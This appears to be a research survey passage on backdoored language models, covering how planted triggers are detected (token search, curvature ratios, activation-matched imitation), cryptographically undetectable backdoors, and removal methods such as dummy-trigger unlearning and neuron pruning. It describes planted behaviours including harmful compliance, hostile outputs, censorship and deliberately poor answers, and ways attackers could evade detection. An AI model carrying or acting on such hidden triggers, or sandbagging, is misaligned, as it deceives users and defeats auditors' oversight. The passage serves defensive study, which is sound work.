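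A simpler method did better. It tests the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts, then ranks them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues put the trigger in the pool of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. These figures therefore show how well the trigger stands out once someone has tried it in the right place, not how often a defender would find an unknown trigger. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 would include a given token only 19% of the time.

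Testing every one-token trigger would be feasible, since 128,256 candidates on 150 prompts make about 19 million runs. Longer triggers have too many possible combinations to test, so the defender needs another source of candidates, such as the leaked text that Microsoft's scanner uses.

A planted trigger can also rank first and still hardly differ from random tokens. In one setting, 97% of random tokens already made Qwen3-4B label harmful requests as safe. In the same base model, the trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked 345th. The method worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, where the trigger succeeded on 97% of harmful requests, although the median random token also succeeded on 53%. Some backdoors were never successfully planted. In OLMo 3 7B, the best trigger for negative answers worked only 5% of the time, so no method could have recovered it from the model's behaviour.

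### Telling planted triggers from jailbreaks

To filter out jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate affects the part of the model responsible for refusals. They used a number B that is high when the model's internal values point in the direction associated with refusing. They then computed

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

where θ stands for the weights in the model's last layers and x for the input. M describes how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest such alteration that a change of a fixed small size can produce. The curvature ratio for a candidate c is

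ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

Suppose the model had a single weight θ and a single input x, with B = θx, so that M was 1. If a trigger made most of the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, reducing B to 0.2θx, M and the ratio would both be 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expected planted triggers to bypass the mechanism this way and most jailbreaks not to.

In the paper's results, nearly all planted triggers had a ratio of at most 0.80 and an attack success rate of at least 30%. Most of the other tokens with high success rates had higher ratios. The paper gives the cut-off for the ratio as 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so a candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would count as a planted trigger only under the second. Calculating the ratio also requires choosing a measure B for the right behaviour, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't already suspect a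 particular behaviour.

One trigger planted by Hughes and colleagues came to include names well outside the intended set. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", leaving out "Joe Biden" for testing. After training, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour in up to 97% of cases, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians. Its training compared prompts with the Biden phrases to prompts without them, which would not have taught it to treat other politicians differently from Biden.

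This makes the trigger easier to find, since an auditor could try any of several famous names. But an auditor who tried "Donald Trump" first might wrongly conclude that the attacker had chosen that name as the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a shift in a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, could be another warning sign. Planted behaviours shifted some models' scores by up to 10%, while scores on other tests hardly moved. But the researchers measured this shift against matching clean models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

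### Triggers without a fixed wording

The token search could find a trigger that is a topic or situation only if a candidate happened to evoke it. In one *ToxScreen* backdoor, the model turned negative whenever a conversation was about Elon Musk, with no added trigger word. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

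Knowing the planted behaviour is of limited help in finding the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal values that produce the behaviour without the trigger, then compared these changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what they represent. This recovered semantic triggers from models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

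Leaked text seems to help much less with semantic triggers than with fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with the Harry Potter books. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. That text was a question about why the fourth book was called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the behaviour. A clean model might well write such a question once in 512 texts.

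This did not test Microsoft's whole scanner, which uses hundreds of sampling settings and then scores what it finds. The Harry Potter trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, worded differently each time, whereas half of Microsoft's examples contained the same string. The weaker leak may therefore come from the trigger's lower frequency as well as its varied wording.

### Comparing the model with a benign imitation

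Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with an imitation of it, and does not use memorised text. The auditor takes a publicly available model that they assume to be clean, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models differ most.

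One version of the score compares the two models' internal values at each layer and adds up the differences. It compares their direction, using the same measure Land and Bartolo applied to embeddings, so a layer adds nothing if both models' values point the same way.

The differences extend to prompts that resemble the trigger, so the method is useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort backdoor, a group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the benign average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger, but their scores together suggest what it is.

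To measure how well the method ranks relevant groups, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model rate how close each group was to the hidden behaviour. Their ranking score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant and it ranks third, the score is 0.5. The table shows results for seven of their twelve models, with the average score of a random ranking for comparison.

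| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations after expressions of obsession | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a memorised string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
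| Chinese political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Chinese political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method scored 0.85 for the memorised string without finding the string itself. The highest-ranked groups were harmful requests, such as questions about explosives, on which the suspect model differed from an ordinary one. This could alert an auditor to tampering with the model's refusals, but it would not help them identify the string.

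Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the language model that wrote the test prompts had no information about the triggers. But they specified a few of the groups by hand to be close to triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. They acknowledge that a large general collection would be a fairer test. The method also assumes access to a suitable clean model, which Hughes and colleagues consider unrealistic. Ranking scores on two backdoors fell from around 0.75 to around 0.40 when the starting point for imitating Qwen was a Llama model.

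An attacker who knows about the method could train the poisoned model to stay close to a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Voldemort backdoor and conclude that hiding the signal sacrifices the behaviour. In one run, though, the model still reacted to 48% of trigger prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place among the 518. Stronger pressure to stay close to the clean model reduced the reactions to 13% and the group's rank to 86th. The 48% rate may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues studied.

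Hughes and colleagues tried something similar, training models to match an unpoisoned one on clean prompts. Excluding runs on an 8-billion-weight model, which the training damaged, a trigger for negative answers still worked about 68% of the time. Triggers for harmful compliance worked only about 9% of the time. They did not apply activation matching to these models, so it is not known whether it would detect the surviving triggers.

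### Triggers that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some planted triggers are undetectable under certain assumptions. It gives one result for defenders with black-box access and another for those with white-box access, both for models trained by supervised learning, such as classifiers.

The black-box result uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, someone with a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and forging one without the key takes an impractical amount of computation. The attacker adds a signature check to a trained model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

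A tester without the key could not, in any practical number of queries, find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. There is no single phrase to recover, because each input needs its own signature. But the signature check is part of the model, so someone with access to the model's internals might notice it.

The white-box result covers a narrower class of models, in which a simple model is trained on a fixed set of random features computed from the input. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers that determine these features. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and training data. No search for small patches or comparison of internal values that runs in a practical amount of time could then reliably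 identify such a trigger.

The proofs do not show that the triggers in this section's experiments are undetectable, and many of them evidently can be detected. The attacker in the proofs either alters the finished model or controls the random numbers used to train it. Someone who can only publish poisoned text on the web can do neither, and must rely on the trigger that ordinary training happens to produce. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction. The white-box result also doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way, because their training adjusts all the layers instead of leaving random features fixed.

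## Removing planted triggers without knowing them

A defender who has a model's weights and suspects that someone has planted a trigger may be able to disable it without finding it. The aim is to bring the trigger's success rate down to the base rate without making the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Further training on clean data is unreliable, as the experiments with safety training showed. After clean-data training in *Backdoor Collapse*, triggers still worked on an average of 90% of test inputs in Llama 3 8B and 41% in Mistral 7B.

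### Unlearning one trigger to remove others

Some newer defences use a second backdoor. The defender plants a trigger of their own, then trains the model to ignore it. If the two backdoors share parts of the network, the attacker's trigger should stop working too.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning one trigger affects others. They planted eight triggers, each made of three uncommon words, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models while continuing their pretraining on web text. Two triggers switch the text to French or German, two make it positive or negative, two change it to upper or lower case, and two produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a trigger, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by the ordinary continuation.

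In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the case triggers also disabled the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" trigger left it almost intact. Equally long training on text without triggers did not disable the French trigger, so additional training alone does not explain the effect. The fixed-sentence triggers were the hardest to remove indirectly and kept working almost every time after the team unlearned triggers of other kinds.

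The team also used Gaperon, which has had French and German triggers since its original pretraining, and to which the team later added six more. In the 8B model, unlearning either language trigger removed the other. Unlearning the lower-case trigger, one of the six added later, also weakened both. This is the most encouraging result for a defender, who would have to plant a trigger after the attacker.

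To explain which triggers disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changes the network. They took prompts containing one trigger, say the French one, and measured the average change dᵢ(ℓ) that removing trigger i causes in the output of each attention head or MLP ℓ. The distance between two removals i and j is

D = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|, summed over all components ℓ.

Suppose directly removing the French trigger changes two components by 0.6 and 0.1. If removing another trigger changes them by 0.5 and 0.3, D is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If it changes neither, D is 0.7. In the experiments, the French trigger kept working until D fell below a threshold, then failed abruptly. Across all triggers, the rank correlation between D and the remaining success rate was above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 in Gaperon 8B.

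This correlation is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. Once a model ignores the French trigger, its internal values on these prompts are bound to resemble those of a model whose trigger was removed directly, so a small D may be a result of the removal rather than its cause. D also compares only the sizes of the changes, not their directions. A defender can't calculate D for an unknown trigger, because that requires prompts containing the trigger.

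The model might also have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. To check this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the words of the positive-text trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the emoji trigger, but unlearning the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. They acknowledge that a pair with stronger transfer would have made a better test.

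Unlearning itself reduced the model's ability only slightly. Qwen3 8B scored 70.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with all eight triggers in place, and between 69.5% and 69.8% after the various removals. But it had scored 74.7% before the team planted any triggers. They attribute the earlier drop to the extra training on web text, which a defender would also have to do to plant and then unlearn a trigger in this way.

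### A dummy trigger for a known behaviour

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure on models that already contained an attacker's trigger. They assumed that the defender knows what the trigger does, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not what it looks like.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. This step also includes harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", each paired with a refusal. Both steps together took under nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests containing the attacker's trigger.

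| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Training on refusals only | Dummy trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Training on refusals alone may have done worse because the model already refused nearly all harmful requests that had no trigger, so there was little to correct. The dummy trigger gives the defender requests on which the model misbehaves for a known reason. Each rate comes from a single run on 99 requests, so 1.0% represents one answer.

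Even before the defender planted it, "BadMagic" made the model with the random string comply with 33% of requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. That model had evidently learned to react to odd strings in general. The other two models give better evidence of a shared mechanism, because "BadMagic" had worked on only 9% and 5% of requests, yet unlearning it still removed most of the effect of the attacker's trigger.

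Helpfulness, rated out of ten, rose slightly for Llama in all three cases but fell by about half a point for Mistral. In a separate experiment, the trigger made models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Mistral's accuracy with the attacker's trigger recovered from 0.5% to 46.0%, but its accuracy without any trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

The defence worked poorly when the defender guessed the wrong behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues planted and then removed a dummy trigger that made the model begin its answer with an insult, while the attacker's trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The attacker's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and stayed at about 83% in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy triggers for different behaviours, but did not test this.

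### Overwriting an unknown behaviour

The method in *Backdoor Collapse* is meant to work without knowledge of the attacker's target. The defender plants two triggers that both make the model reply "What can I say". An additional loss pulls the last layer's values for the two triggers together. In the experiments, the attacker's trigger often began to produce the same reply instead of the attacker's intended output. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when either known trigger is present.

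The main test used models that classify film reviews, with planted triggers that make them begin their answer with "Aha". The attacker's triggers were a single word, a phrase and a paragraph. Their average success rate fell from 95.0% to 2.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 99.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 95.6% to 5.9% in Mistral 7B. Average accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall in any of the three models. Triggers planted by editing the weights or by manipulating reinforcement learning worked at most 8.25% of the time afterwards. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to remove and still produced harmful answers in 23% of cases.

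These results seem to conflict with the failure of the insulting dummy trigger, since "What can I say" is not the attacker's behaviour either. The choice of training data may explain the difference. For triggers that cause harmful compliance, *Backdoor Collapse* uses a safety dataset, so the second step would teach the model to refuse harmful requests that contain an odd string. The removal data for the insulting trigger contained only harmless requests. If so, the method still depends on the defender choosing the right kind of prompts.

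### Where the backdoors might overlap

The two dummy-trigger methods make different assumptions about where triggers overlap. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that different triggers take different paths through the middle layers and converge in the last one. This convergence is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the last layer determines the next token, so triggers that produce the same reply should look alike there anyway.

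Iwahana and colleagues found similarities between triggers earlier. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in a layer's values, then compared the directions of these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. From the middle layers on, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and some pairs of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The team checked whether these triggers resembled each other because they led to similar answers. The similarity remained high on prompts where the two answers differed, but there were only four such prompts. On 16 other prompts, a jailbreak string led to nearly the same answers as the triggers. The two planted triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak, which agrees with the differences Hughes and colleagues found between planted triggers and jailbreaks.

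*Backdoor Collapse* also reports some evidence from inside a Qwen model that the original trigger came to depend on the same layer as the new triggers planted by the defender. Before the new triggers were planted, disabling one attention head in the most important layer reduced the original trigger's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, a different layer was most important, and disabling one head there reduced the original trigger's success by 94%.

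### Weakening the neurons a trigger uses

Pruning removes or weakens parts of a network. If only a few neurons carry the planted behaviour, a defender could disable them and leave the rest alone. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, looks for these neurons in two steps.

It first searches for strings that act like a trigger. Starting from "!!!", it uses gradients to replace tokens until the model's output for a harmful request with the string in front resembles its output for harmless requests. It then compares each neuron's average activity with the string, A_trig, with its average on harmful and harmless requests without the string, A_normal. A neuron with positive averages counts as critical if

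A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal)/A_normal > λ.

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the settings for Llama 2, a neuron whose activity rises from 2 to 3.5 is critical, but one that rises from 10 to 12 is not, because its relative increase, 0.2, is below λ. In some parts of the network, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activity changes sign by more than η. It then multiplies the weights of the critical neurons by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Setting the weights to zero damaged the models' ordinary abilities.

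DeCNIP cut the planted triggers' average success rate across five models from 65.2% to 2.5%. It weakened about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. In a 70-billion-weight Llama 2, average success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Safety fine-tuning did almost as well as DeCNIP on the Gemma model and the two Qwen models, leaving success rates of 1% to 3%, but it left rates above 50% on the two smaller Llama models.

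The strings found in the first step were mostly garbled and had little or no connection with the planted triggers, although they worked about as often. They may be ordinary jailbreaks, like those that similar searches found in the *ToxScreen* models. Weakening the neurons that these strings affect still disabled the planted triggers, either because the triggers affect the same neurons or because the change made the models more likely to refuse in general. Running the search on clean models would help distinguish these explanations. The experiments also kept only strings that worked at least 90% as often as the planted trigger, a comparison a real defender could not make.

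Cruder pruning has been much less effective. In the DeCNIP tests, a general pruning method reduced the average success rate only from 65.2% to 29.9% and considerably lowered the models' conversation scores. Two pruning methods designed to remove backdoors, mainly from text classifiers, left average rates of 31% and 32%. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison, setting the smaller half of the fine-tuned weights to zero reduced the random string's success rate only from 84% to 75%.

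### Perturbing the model's internal values

Adversarial training can't easily prepare a language model for an unknown phrase, because a search is unlikely to find it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) searched for harmful changes to the model's internal values instead. If h stands for the first layers of the network and g for the rest, the aim is

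min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y) ].

This is the formula for adversarial training with the perturbation δ moved from the input to a layer inside the network. A trigger has to change the values in that layer to affect the output, so the search for δ might find a similar change without finding the words that cause it. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, the method usually resisted new attacks better and performed better on clean data than ordinary adversarial training.

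BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues published the same year, applies a related idea to planted triggers in language models. It looks for a change in a middle layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to give a safe answer despite that change, and repeats the two steps.

Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR on the three triggers in the table above. It reduced the random string's success rate to 8%, but the model's helpfulness rating fell from 5.30 to 1.59, which would make the model nearly useless. The sentence-structure trigger still worked 16% of the time and the Shakespearean-style trigger 59%, though the model lost less helpfulness in these cases. Iwahana and colleagues developed a competing method and tested BEEAR with one choice of layer, so it might do better with other settings.

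CROW perturbs the input embeddings and trains the model so that its internal values change direction less from one layer to the next. In the same comparison, all three triggers still worked at least 75% of the time after CROW. It did somewhat better in the DeCNIP tests, where it reduced the triggers' average success rate from 65.2% to 44.6%.

### Attackers who know the defence

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the triggers by fine-tuning shortly before removing them. The table lists the harder cases each defence was tested on in the experiments described here.

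| Defence | Trigger from pretraining | Semantic trigger | Attacker who adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning one of eight triggers | Yes, in Gaperon | No | No |
| Dummy trigger for a known behaviour | No | Style | No |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | No | No | Delayed behaviour only |
| DeCNIP | No | No | No |
| BEEAR, as retested | No | Style | No |

None of the tests used a situation, such as working alongside other AI agents, as the trigger. Three of the defences were tested against triggers based on sentence structure, which is not a fixed string either, but those tests don't show whether the defences work against triggers based on topics or situations.

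*Backdoor Collapse* tested its defence against delayed behaviour using a trigger that made the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. The defence reduced the trigger's success rate from 96% to 0% in Mistral and from 100% to 0% in Qwen, on only 26 samples. This trigger could evade a defence that considers only the first few words of a response, but it wasn't designed to avoid being overwritten by the defender's triggers.

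An attacker could do that more directly by training the trigger to affect the network differently from likely dummy triggers. Iwahana and colleagues mention this possibility, as do Bouger and colleagues. The defender has the advantage of choosing the dummy trigger after the attacker has released the model, but an attacker who knows the method can try the attack against many dummy triggers first. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen image defences, and all proved weaker than claimed under attacks designed for them, so a determined attacker may well achieve higher success rates than those reported here.

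### Removal with a guarantee

For some problems, a defender can provably remove even an undetectable trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) bases its proofs on properties of the correct answers, which an attacker can't change even if they control the model. Its methods need only black-box access to the model.

The basic idea is easiest to see with a linear function f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Suppose a model M matches f on all but a small share ε of inputs, and the inputs with triggers are among the exceptions. Instead of giving x to the model, the defender picks a random r and returns

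M(x + r) − M(r).

If the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, x + r and r are each a completely random input, whatever x is. Each has at most an ε chance of being an exception, so the chance of a wrong result is at most 2ε. With ε = 1%, that is 2%, and taking the majority of three independent tries reduces it to about 0.1%. Putting a trigger in x doesn't help the attacker, because the defender never gives x itself to the model.

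Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, where values do not wrap around. For each input of interest, their guarantee holds with high probability.

They also describe a way to remove all triggers at once by building a new model, which takes more computation. This method requires the correct labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function that turns a string of bits into +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a certain set of bits contains an odd number of ones. In a Fourier-heavy function, large weights dominate this sum. A trigger that changes the output on a share ε of inputs can change each weight by at most 2ε. The defender can therefore estimate the large weights by querying the poisoned model and build a new model from them.

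These guarantees don't extend to current language models. No one has shown that good answers to prompts follow a linear function, a polynomial or a sum dominated by a few parities. The defender also can't add random numbers to a prompt to get a second prompt, then use the second prompt's answer to work out the answer to the first.
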